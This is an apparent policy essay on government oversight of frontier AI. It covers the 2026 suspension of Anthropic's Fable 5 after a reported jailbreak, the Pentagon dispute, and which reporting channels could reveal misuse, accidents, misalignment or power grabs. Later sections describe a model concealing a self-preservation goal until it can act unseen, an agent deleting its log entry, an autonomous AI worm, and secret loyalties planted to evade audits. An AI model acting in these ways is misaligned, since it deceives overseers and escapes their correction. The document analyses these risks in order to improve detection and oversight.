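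Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, reported a jailbreak to the government. Administration officials believed that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic disagreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Fable wrote code to exploit one of them, but every other model the company tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

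A neutral tester could have settled this by running the same prompts on Fable, Mythos and some older models. CAISI, the US testing centre, did test the safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but the public has only the company's word for what the government found. Days after President Trump signed an order on frontier models on June 2, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

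The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, in a letter that gave no details of the danger. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to earlier warnings had led to the order. A source close to the company said officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

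Export controls were a poor fit for the problem. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, while a foreign engineer at Anthropic who might have helped fix it lost access to the model. Officials probably chose export law because it let them act immediately and no statute gave them a general power to recall an AI model.

The Commerce Department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. The directive lasted 18 days by the dates in Digital Policy Alert. De Mooy counts 19, presumably because customers did not get Fable back until July 1.

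By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests and research. Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The new classifier dealt with the jailbreak, but it is less clear why ending the suspension also involved free computing power. Anthropic says, however, that its promises partly reflect work it was already doing.

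### GPT-5.6 and approval by customer

While Fable was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* cites a report of a staff memo in which Sam Altman said the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices reportedly made the decision because of the same concerns about hacking.

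OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that officials considered uncooperative. It complied, but said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Officials did not issue an export order this time. De Mooy sees no legal basis for the process beyond government pressure, and thinks developers probably decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

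The delay also gave the government time to finish its testing framework, according to an Axios report that Hashim cites. If so, customers waited partly because officials weren't ready, regardless of the model's risks.

### Executive Order 14409

That framework comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2. The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

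All of this is voluntary. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Four weeks after Trump signed it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Hashim calls the result a de facto licensing regime. The administration didn't technically break its own rule, because the directive relied on export-control powers and the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact. But a developer that declines a voluntary review now has to consider how officials might use those powers. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

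The framework was due on August 1. According to De Mooy, the White House then said it would keep the framework secret. She adds that about 100 organisations had approved access under unpublished criteria. She contrasts this with the export rules for encryption. There, the government published the key lengths that triggered controls, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified.

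The review could help defend against hackers. If open-weight models keep matching the hacking ability of closed models within four to seven months, a month of early access would give hospitals and banks a significant head start on fixing their software. But the review would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help make a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to identify the risks. The review is also tied to release, so a developer could use a model internally for months without one, and reviewers might never learn of a case like the hypothetical agent that deleted its log entry.

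### An emergency response or unchecked discretion?

Officials had a reasonable case for acting on June 12. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that an earlier version of Mythos was the first model to take over an entire simulated corporate network. If Amazon's jailbreak had been as serious as the administration believed, leaving Fable online would have given more people that ability every hour. Suspending Fable could prevent irreversible harm, such as an attack on a hospital, and Anthropic could restore the service later. Hashim is frustrated that the government acted without defined standards, but thinks it was good that it acted at all.

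This argument justifies a suspension of several days much better than it justifies one of 18 days. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and government testers could probably have checked that claim within a week. Officials may have had more evidence that they couldn't publish. But without a written explanation, even a classified one that a judge or a congressional committee could read, nobody outside the executive branch could tell whether they did.

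Anthropic also objected that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so a standard of recalling any model that has one would, if applied consistently, stop almost all new releases. The company has an obvious interest in saying this, but if it is right, every model would fail the standard and officials could choose which company to enforce it against.

### Coercion and the Pentagon dispute

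Officials could misuse what they learn about frontier AI in at least three ways: to coerce a developer, to seize its models or the company itself, or to favour political and commercial allies. They could also lose the information through leaks or theft. The evidence for these dangers varies a great deal. Coercion has the most, largely because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*,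 which summarises a court filing.

On February 27, 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth made a formal determination on March 3, and the department barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. He designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two different laws, and the courts have reached opposite results:

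| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: struck down | September 25, 2026: upheld, 2–1 |
| Main reasoning | The law does not cover a company that enforces contract limits in good faith | Training a model to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" it, whatever the motive |
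| Finding on retaliation | The department violated Anthropic's right to free speech | The contract dispute, rather than Anthropic's advocacy, caused the ban |

The California judge, Rita Lin, wrote that the government wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising the government (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of public advocacy for AI safety. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court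 would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

This was a dispute between a customer and a supplier, and the Pentagon did not need a safety report to start it. It shows that officials are willing to put heavy pressure on a developer, but it isn't a clear case of using safety information to do so. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still make companies less candid. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on Anthropic's own admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". Any honest report on how a model refuses dangerous requests contains a similar admission. A cautious lawyer might now advise a company that sells to the Pentagon to describe its safeguards as vaguely as the law allows.

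The June directive comes closer to state misuse, because officials acted on a technical report about a safeguard and obtained promises that went well beyond fixing it. But they also had a plausible safety reason, so coercion is suspected but not established. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI received a request, but this is weak evidence of unequal treatment because OpenAI had not yet released its model and agreed to wait.

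### Seizure

The US government is not publicly known to have seized a frontier model or developer. It came closest in February, when Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Forcing a company to sell a service would still fall well short of taking its weights. The June directive restricted who could use Anthropic's models but left the company in possession of them.

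Government seizure of a model is only a fear for now, but lawmakers should consider it when they decide what companies must report. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report who possessed each model's weights and how those weights were protected. Officials need those facts to judge whether foreign spies could steal a model, but they would need much the same facts to seize it themselves.

### Political and commercial favour

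Officials can do a company a valuable favour by putting it on the list of approved users. If a software company gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors, it can find and fix flaws in its products first, which may win it customers. De Mooy fears that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for a place on the list. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the government over the Fable and Mythos bans, claiming that the harm to its business was "existential".

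No published evidence shows that officials gave access to friends or withheld it from critics. A sensible official would start with companies that protect power grids and banks, and that alone might produce a list of about 100. But personal relations do seem to have affected the talks, even though they have no bearing on whether Fable's classifiers work. The administration reportedly found Dario Amodei "too difficult to talk to", so a co-founder, Tom Brown, replaced him in White House meetings. Hashim recounts that Trump told Axios he had considered Anthropic a national security threat until he talked to Amodei at the G7 summit and found him "nice" and "smart".

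The allegations that Commerce officials obstructed investigations involving Nvidia's chips are somewhat stronger evidence of commercial favour, though the department denies them. If they are true, commercial influence can also lead a government to ignore what it knows.

### Leaks and theft

The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber threat information in federal systems could attract attackers. No theft from the 2026 reviews has become public, but the NSA has lost dangerous material before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the agency. Attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals that May.

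The damage from a breach would depend on which records got out. A description of a jailbreak may fit on a page, and criminals could use it until the developer blocks the technique. Stolen weights would be useful for years, but the order mentions only "access" to models, which need not include a copy. The most tempting target may be the clearinghouse that the order also creates, in which the Treasury and other agencies work with companies to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Hackers could use a list of unfixed flaws to choose what to attack.

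The NSA might also be tempted to use this material itself, because it breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones. After reviewing a model's hacking ability, it might want to keep using the model and prefer that some of the flaws the model finds stay unrepaired. The order requires rules on confidentiality, insider risk and how the government may use the models, but if those rules are part of the secret framework, outsiders can't judge them.

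### China's filing system

China shows what can happen when one office handles both safety review and content control. Since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services can influence opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The rules require their models to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. The regulator can also ask companies to explain their training data and algorithms.

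A technical standard from 2024 describes the assessment in detail. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each type of political or discriminatory content and at least 20 for each other type. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. Under the standard, companies should also pay attention to long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or help make biological weapons, but there is no comparable test for these dangers.

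Some of this is ordinary consumer protection, since the standard also covers discrimination and privacy violations. But when the regulator asks a company about its training data, the company may not know whether the concern is dangerous chemistry or criticism of the Communist Party, and it needs the same office's approval either way. This gives developers a strong reason to make their models politically obedient and less reason to report dangers the test doesn't measure.

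China designed its rules to control content from the start, so they are weak evidence that an American safety review would turn into censorship. The US government already sets political conditions on the models it buys, under a 2025 order against "woke AI", but there is no public evidence that the 2026 reviews considered models' political answers. Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking ability, so it is worse at catching other catastrophic risks but leaves officials less room to ask about politics.

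### Which safeguards would have helped?

Purpose limits would forbid officials from using information from a safety review for anything else, such as contract disputes, tax investigations or immigration cases. They wouldn't have helped Anthropic much against the Pentagon, which already knew about the restrictions on Claude from its contract. They would matter more once reviews become routine. The main difficulty is enforcement, because an official can't forget what a report said and can usually find another reason for a decision. A stronger version would make the agency prove that its evidence came from outside the review.

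Written reasons would have made a bigger difference in June. If Commerce had been required to state which capability the jailbreak unlocked and which other models lacked it, Anthropic could have answered that claim directly. The company has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to discover. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak would score close to zero on added ability. The government shouldn't adopt a scale written by the companies without testing it first, but some public scale would make it easier to spot an official treating similar jailbreaks differently. Technical details that might help an attacker could stay in a classified annex.

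De Mooy wants every review to have a maximum length, after which the developer can release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its basis. This would discourage officials from stalling. But the reviewers have few staff, and a developer might release a dangerous model because the reviewers were too busy to finish checking it. A better rule for emergencies might let officials suspend a model at once for seven days, then require written evidence for each extension. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to justify the Fable suspension by June 19, eleven days before it ended.

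Courts can make such a rule binding, though they are often slow. Lin's August ruling came 177 days after Hegseth's determination, and the D.C. Circuit's came after 206 days. Lin had temporarily blocked one designation in March, so emergency relief within weeks is possible. But the D.C. Circuit held that a hearing after the ban was enough, given the need to act quickly. Judges are generally reluctant to second-guess officials on national security. A company that needs the government's approval for its next model may also prefer not to sue. Anthropic complied with the June directive the same evening and negotiated.

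Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can read classified records and would be well placed to check who got early access and why. But they can only investigate and recommend, and the president can dismiss them, as Trump did to about 17 in one night in January 2025. The executive branch would find it harder to suppress reports to Congress. De Mooy proposes publishing yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the government decided, with prompt public notice of any restriction. Congressional committees could receive the classified details. Members of the president's party may not want to ask awkward questions, but Democrats won both houses in November, so the next Congress is likely to ask more.

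The last safeguard is to split information between several bodies. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose secretary is fighting Anthropic in court. It would be safer for a civilian centre to test the models and give the Pentagon only the conclusions it needs to defend its networks. Splitting information can hide a danger, because a clue may seem harmless to an agency that doesn't have the others. The civilian centre could reduce this risk by passing on urgent warnings immediately while keeping test records and companies' trade secrets to itself.

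### The Senate draft

The Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models would also let a company challenge the decision in federal court. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, says the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have and disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests. Nobody had published a text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

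A clear power of this kind would be better than relying on export law, and Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Officials would have less need to improvise, and judges would have a standard to apply. However, every later administration would inherit the power, including one that wanted to punish a critic. The right to go to court would be worth little if the government could keep its evidence from the judge, or if a company had to wait six months to win. The choice of tester also matters, because a court is likely to rely heavily on the technical finding it receives. If that finding comes from an agency whose leaders the president can fire within days, the company may have no independent evidence to bring to court.

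## Which dangers each source of information can reveal

Information that reveals one danger may not reveal another. Chip export records could help officials find a secret training project abroad, but they wouldn't show that a model was deceiving its developer. For each channel and each of the four pathways, the table shows what officials might learn, how early, and whose account they would be relying on. The last row covers victims and outside researchers. Most reporting laws give them no formal role, although Hugging Face noticed the July breach before OpenAI did.

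| Channel | Misuse | Accident | Misalignment | Power grab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Results of weapons and hacking tests; around release; developer's word | Known weaknesses and safety plans; around release; developer's word | Results of any tests for deception; around release; developer's word | Perhaps who may use internal models; months ahead; possibly the plotters' own word |
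| Incident reports | Attacks by customers; days or weeks after the developer notices; developer's word | Failures and near misses; days or weeks after the developer notices; developer's word | Bad behaviour that staff catch; days or weeks later; developer's word | Almost nothing, because plotters won't report themselves |
| Inspections and audits | Weak filters or poor security; possibly before an attack; auditor's word | Missing monitoring or back-ups; possibly before a failure; auditor's word | Gaps in logs and oversight; during internal use, with enough access; auditor's word | Unexplained access or training changes; possibly before the attempt; auditor's word |
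| Whistleblowers | Ignored warnings about safeguards; at any time; an employee's word | Skipped tests or repairs; at any time; an employee's word | Suspicious behaviour that managers dismissed; at any time; an employee's word | Secret orders; possibly before the attempt; a witness's word |
| Testing institutes | What a model could do for an attacker; weeks before release or later; officials' own tests | Unreliable behaviour; weeks before release or later; officials' own tests | Deception, unless the model hides it; weeks before release or later; officials' own tests | A secret loyalty, if testers get the right model; before its use; officials' own tests |
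| Chip records | Large stocks in suspicious hands; months ahead; sellers' and owners' word | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | A large unexplained cluster; months ahead; sellers' and owners' word |
| Cloud records | Who is renting many chips; before or during training; provider's word | Almost nothing | An agent renting servers; during the event; provider's word | A hidden project on rented chips; before or during training; provider's word |
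| Victims and outside researchers | An attack or a demonstration of one; during or after it; their own word | Harm outside the company; during or after it; their own word | An agent's attack on outsiders; during or after it; their own word | The attempt itself, probably too late; witnesses' word |

Accidents are the easiest of the four pathways to learn about, because nobody intended them and the AI system isn't hiding anything. The developer may be embarrassed, but its engineers usually want to know what went wrong. In each of the other three, someone, or the system itself, may try to keep officials from finding out.

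### Misuse of hosted and open models

How much a developer knows about misuse depends on where its model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so the host can log each request, block it or suspend the account. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and people had to step in at only four to six important decisions. Anthropic could describe the campaign in this detail because the attackers were using its service.

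With hosted models, a government could hear about misuse while it was happening, but it would have to trust the developer to look for misuse and report it. A careful attacker could also spread the work across several companies so that none of them saw enough to worry about.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can run it on their own computers, and the developer has no logs of what they do with it and no accounts to suspend. Guan and colleagues built a program that spread by itself across an isolated test network, generating attacks for each machine as it went. It relied on an open-weight model that ran locally on a single graphics chip, so no AI company could have seen the attacks or stopped them. Over 15 week-long trials, the program spread to an average of 62% of the network's 33 machines.

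The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* calls every online device a potential target, which is more than the experiment showed. The researchers had given the test machines common security weaknesses and let every machine reach every other, which they describe as a worst case. A security executive quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* says real company networks are messier, which makes it harder for a worm to spread. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately gave the program no means of hiding, which a criminal would probably add.

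Most of the usual channels would reveal very little during such an attack. The developer couldn't observe the attack and so couldn't report it, one chip is far below any threshold in the chip and cloud rules, and a criminal working alone has no employees to report him. The victims would probably notice first. In the trials the program took about five days to reach half the network, which would give an alert company time to call an agency, provided it knew which one to call. Guan and colleagues expect attacks to leave less time as models become cheaper and faster to run.

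Officials can download an open model's weights without anyone's permission and test them for as long as they like, whereas the British and American institutes need a developer's agreement to test a closed model. So a government can learn more about what an open model can do than about a closed one, but much less about what people are doing with it. But if testing starts after release, the results can only help defenders prepare.

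The tests could also be falsely reassuring. Researchers had earlier judged small open models too weak to be a serious hacking threat. Guan and colleagues got much better results from one by adding software that supplied the information it lacked. They argue that evaluators should test models together with such software. An institute that tested only the model alone might have told ministers that it posed little threat.

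The Canadian government heard about this danger from the researchers, who informed several official bodies before publishing. That worked well, but it depended on the team's judgement, and another team might have posted its code without warning the government first.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's RAISE Act is poorly suited to open models and agents. They say incident reporting should cover the whole deployment supply chain, which could include the companies that build agents on an open model and the businesses that use those agents. They would also judge risk by how independently a system acts, where it is used and which tools it has, because training compute doesn't indicate any of these.

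Their approach makes most sense for accidents. A hospital whose agent mixed up patients' records could describe the failure even if the model's developer had never heard of the hospital. The approach would reveal deliberate misuse only through reports from honest members of the chain, because the attacker won't file one. Thousands of businesses would also send in reports, many of them trivial. Matias and Zhang recommend common standards and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and both would be essential at that scale.

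### Misalignment that leaves no incident

Incident reports can reveal a danger only after it has caused an incident that someone noticed. In the invented example, the agent deleted its log entry, and an engineer found evidence of this by comparing two copies of the logs. A model that waited longer before misbehaving might not leave any evidence.

Suppose a model has picked up a goal of staying in service and has learned that developers retrain models that admit to such goals. It writes good code, respects its permissions, and answers questions about its aims as its developer would like. It would break a rule only if it had a good chance of getting away with it, and so far it hasn't had one. Its logs are complete and accurate, and the company could truthfully tell every regulator that it has had no incidents or near misses.

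It isn't clear whether any current model has a lasting hidden goal of this kind, and governments would receive the same reports either way.

Testers use evaluations to try to provoke the behaviour early. A tester might leave a password where the model can find it and make the system seem unmonitored. If the model uses the password, the tester has learned something important. If it doesn't, it may be trustworthy, or it may have recognised the test. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a clean result, but it doesn't show that every model trained this way will deceive people.

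Rare behaviour is hard to catch even if the model isn't trying to hide it. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of seeing it even once. A company that gives the model 100,000 tasks a day will have about ten new examples in its records each day.

A monitor that caught half of the ten and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other tasks would raise about 105 alarms a day, five of them correct. A team could read that many flagged transcripts, but an agency with one or two experts could not do so for several developers.

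Internal records can also help explain a suspicious event. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text sometimes reveals a plan that the action alone would not. But the written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading. Investigators can use saved copies of the model from earlier in training to work out when a behaviour first appeared, and the training data may show why.

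Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations rather than from its descriptions of itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, using interpretability and several other methods. The fourth team could only use the model as a customer would, and failed to find it.

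This suggests that a testing institute with ordinary customer access could miss a concealed goal that it would find with deeper access. However, the researchers had planted the problem, and the teams knew they were looking for one. An official examining a commercial model wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and so would have difficulty deciding when to stop looking.

Incident laws don't clearly cover a discovery by a developer's own researchers of strong signs that a model is concealing a goal it hasn't yet acted on. California's definition of an incident requires the model to have deceived its developer in order to get around controls. In Europe, the finding could go into the risk report that companies prepare under the Code of Practice, but that report is normally due when the model goes on sale. A better rule would require developers to promptly report credible evidence of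 a concealed goal, whether or not the model has acted on it. It should also protect them from penalties for the finding itself, since they may otherwise avoid looking for such evidence.

### Models that stay inside the company

A hidden goal is most dangerous in a model that helps to build other models, and the public may not know that such a model exists. Apollo Research's 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* predicts that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them.

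Using AI models to do AI research could create two dangers. The first is a loss of control. A misaligned model that writes training code could make small changes that pass its goals on to its successor. If the successor does a larger share of the work, people will check less of it, and the next change will be easier to hide. The second is a concentration of power. A company whose models do much of its research could pull far ahead of its competitors and the government without releasing anything that would alert them.

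Apollo Research wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. That is less true now that California requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of internal use. But a summary every three months may come too late to reveal either danger. If a model helped train its successor within two months, the state could receive a summary about a system the company had already replaced.

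Computing and electricity use might give outsiders an indirect clue. If a developer kept adding chips and using more power but released nothing new for a year, officials would have a reason to ask what the chips were doing. The explanation might well be innocent, such as a failed training run or a delayed product. U.S. officials would need another way to collect the data, because the proposed chip-tracking rules would not cover chips inside the country.

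### Power grabs with few witnesses

Seizing a country has normally taken a lot of people. Soldiers have to follow the orders, civil servants have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse or talk. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI systems more capable than people could remove this protection, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

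- Leaders of a government or an army replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone.
- Someone at an AI developer builds systems with secret loyalties, which pass security tests, go into service with the army, and later help carry out a coup.
- A few people get exclusive access to far better AI than anyone else has, and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design until they are strong enough to take over.

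Today's AI systems couldn't replace an army, and it is hard to say when or whether later ones could. A plotter would also have to give the systems a lot of power, with few people to check them. A misaligned system might then end up in control instead of the plotter, which would be little better for everyone else.

Each of the three would leave different evidence. Open loyalty to a leader would show up in government contracts, staffing and the instructions officials give their AI systems. AI developers might not mention any of this in their reports. Legislators who approve budgets are more likely to notice that a ministry has replaced thousands of its staff with software that takes orders from one office.

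A secret loyalty is technically similar to a concealed goal, so investigators could look for it with the same methods. But in a power grab, the person who arranges the audit may be the one who planted the loyalty. That person could give the auditors a clean copy of the model and send the army a different one. To prevent this, auditors could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights they tested, and the army could check that its own copy has the same fingerprint. The auditors would have to repeat the audit after every update.

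Records of who can use a model would be most useful for detecting exclusive access. If 400 employees could use a developer's best model in March and only six could in June, an auditor should ask why. Good security might explain the drop, so the auditor would also want to know who the six were, what they had used the model for, and whether anyone outside the group reviewed the logs.

Whistleblowers are probably the most useful source of information about secretly altered models, but AI may reduce the number of people who could come forward. An executive who once needed ten engineers to alter a model secretly might eventually need only one, working with a team of AI agents. That engineer would be the only other human witness, and the executive would have chosen someone loyal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that developers audit models for secret loyalties and share powerful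 systems with several parties, so that no small group has exclusive access. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, which would make it harder for a single developer to control all of those systems.

### When the plotters receive the reports

More visibility could make a coup easier if government officials are themselves plotting it. They would learn from a report about a powerful internal model where it was, what it could do and which employee had become suspicious. They could then silence the employee or offer the company's leaders a deal. This would be much worse than an official using a report to punish a critic.

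Sending reports to a second body would reduce the danger, provided the company or whistleblower sends them directly. SB 53 lets state officials share reports with the Legislature but doesn't require them to, so an official involved in a plot would withhold them.

A legislature is a natural second recipient because it includes the plotters' political opponents. US rules on covert operations are a partial precedent, since they let the president limit the most sensitive briefings to eight congressional leaders from both parties. But the executive provides the information in those briefings, so AI reports would need to go straight to Congress. Legislators can hold hearings and cut off funding, but their majority may support the president, and few of them have technical staff.

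Courts are harder to intimidate and can order people to stop. But they normally act only when somebody brings a case, and nobody can sue over a plan they haven't heard about. Whistleblowers could be allowed to take sealed evidence to a judge, much as American judges already review secret surveillance requests. The judge would need independent technical advice and would rely on others to enforce any order.

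Auditors can investigate firsthand, which legislators and judges rarely do. Their independence depends largely on who employs them. An auditing firm chosen by the developer could lose its contract, and the president can dismiss an inspector general. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so it would be harder for a president to control, but it can only report what it finds.

State governments and other countries could also hold copies. A governor from another party has little reason to conceal a president's plot, and the European AI Office already receives unredacted safety frameworks from some American developers. But neither states nor other countries would know much about classified military systems, where the danger might be greatest. A president could also dismiss a European warning as foreign interference.

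More copies also mean more chances for theft. If each recipient independently had a 5% chance of having its records stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft among four recipients would be about 19%. One way to limit the damage is to keep the details of how the company protects its weights with one agency, and send the other recipients only a short notice stating what kind of system the company has, who can use it and what has changed. They could ask for more if something looked wrong.

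None of this helps if the company's leaders are part of the plot and file false reports. Officials would then need a source that the leaders don't control, such as an embedded evaluator who can publish without permission or an employee who is willing to talk.

### How channels fail together

Extra channels add little if they share a weakness, and a simple calculation shows how little.

Suppose a government has four sources of information, and each reveals 40% of dangerous events. If the sources work independently, the chance that all four miss an event is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%, so together they reveal about 87% of events.

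Now suppose that none of the four channels can work unless the developer notices the event first, which happens half the time, and that each then works 80% of the time. Each channel still catches 40% of all events by itself, but together the four catch only about 50%, because none can catch an event the developer misses.

| Number of channels | Caught if independent | Caught if all depend on the developer |
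|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 87% | 49.9% |
| 5 | 92% | 49.98% |

In the second case, a fifth channel of the same kind would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. A channel that didn't depend on the developer would add much more. It would raise the total to about 55% if it caught just 10% of events, and to about 70% if it caught 40%. The government could also reach about 70% without a new channel by raising the developer's chance of noticing an event from 50% to 70%.

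Officials could easily mistake channels that both depend on the developer for independent ones, or the reverse, because each channel catches the same share of incidents in both cases. Comparing the channels' lists of incidents might even mislead officials. Suppose 100 incidents happen and two channels catch 40 each. About 16 incidents will be on both lists if the channels are independent, and about 32 if both depend on the developer.

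Statisticians sometimes estimate the total number of events by multiplying the lengths of two incomplete lists and dividing by the number of events that appear on both. If 100 events occurred and officials have two lists of 40, an overlap of 16 gives the correct total of 100, but an overlap of 32 gives 50. In the second case, the lists contain 48 different events, so the officials would conclude that they had missed two when they had missed 52.

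Real channels fall between these extremes. A whistleblower usually knows about the same events as the company but may also know about some that managers ignored. The outside evaluators at OpenAI found weaknesses in its monitoring that the company didn't know about, so their information was at least partly independent of the company's. Victims don't depend on the developer for information, but they can notice only the harms that reach them.

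The chance that the developer notices also varies by pathway. It is close to zero when a criminal runs an open model locally, and may be very low when a model conceals its goals. In a power grab, the people at the developer who notice may be the ones plotting it. In all three cases, requiring developers to file more reports would add very little. A government would learn more from inspectors who compare logs themselves, testers with access to the weights, or an office that victims can call.

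Channels can also fail together when the office that receives their reports ignores some of them. If all four independent channels report to one office that ignores 30% of what it receives, the share of events that anyone acts on falls from 87% to about 61%. A second office that received the same reports and independently ignored 30% of them would raise the share to about 79%. It would add nothing if its copies came through the first office, because the reports that the first office ignored would never reach it.
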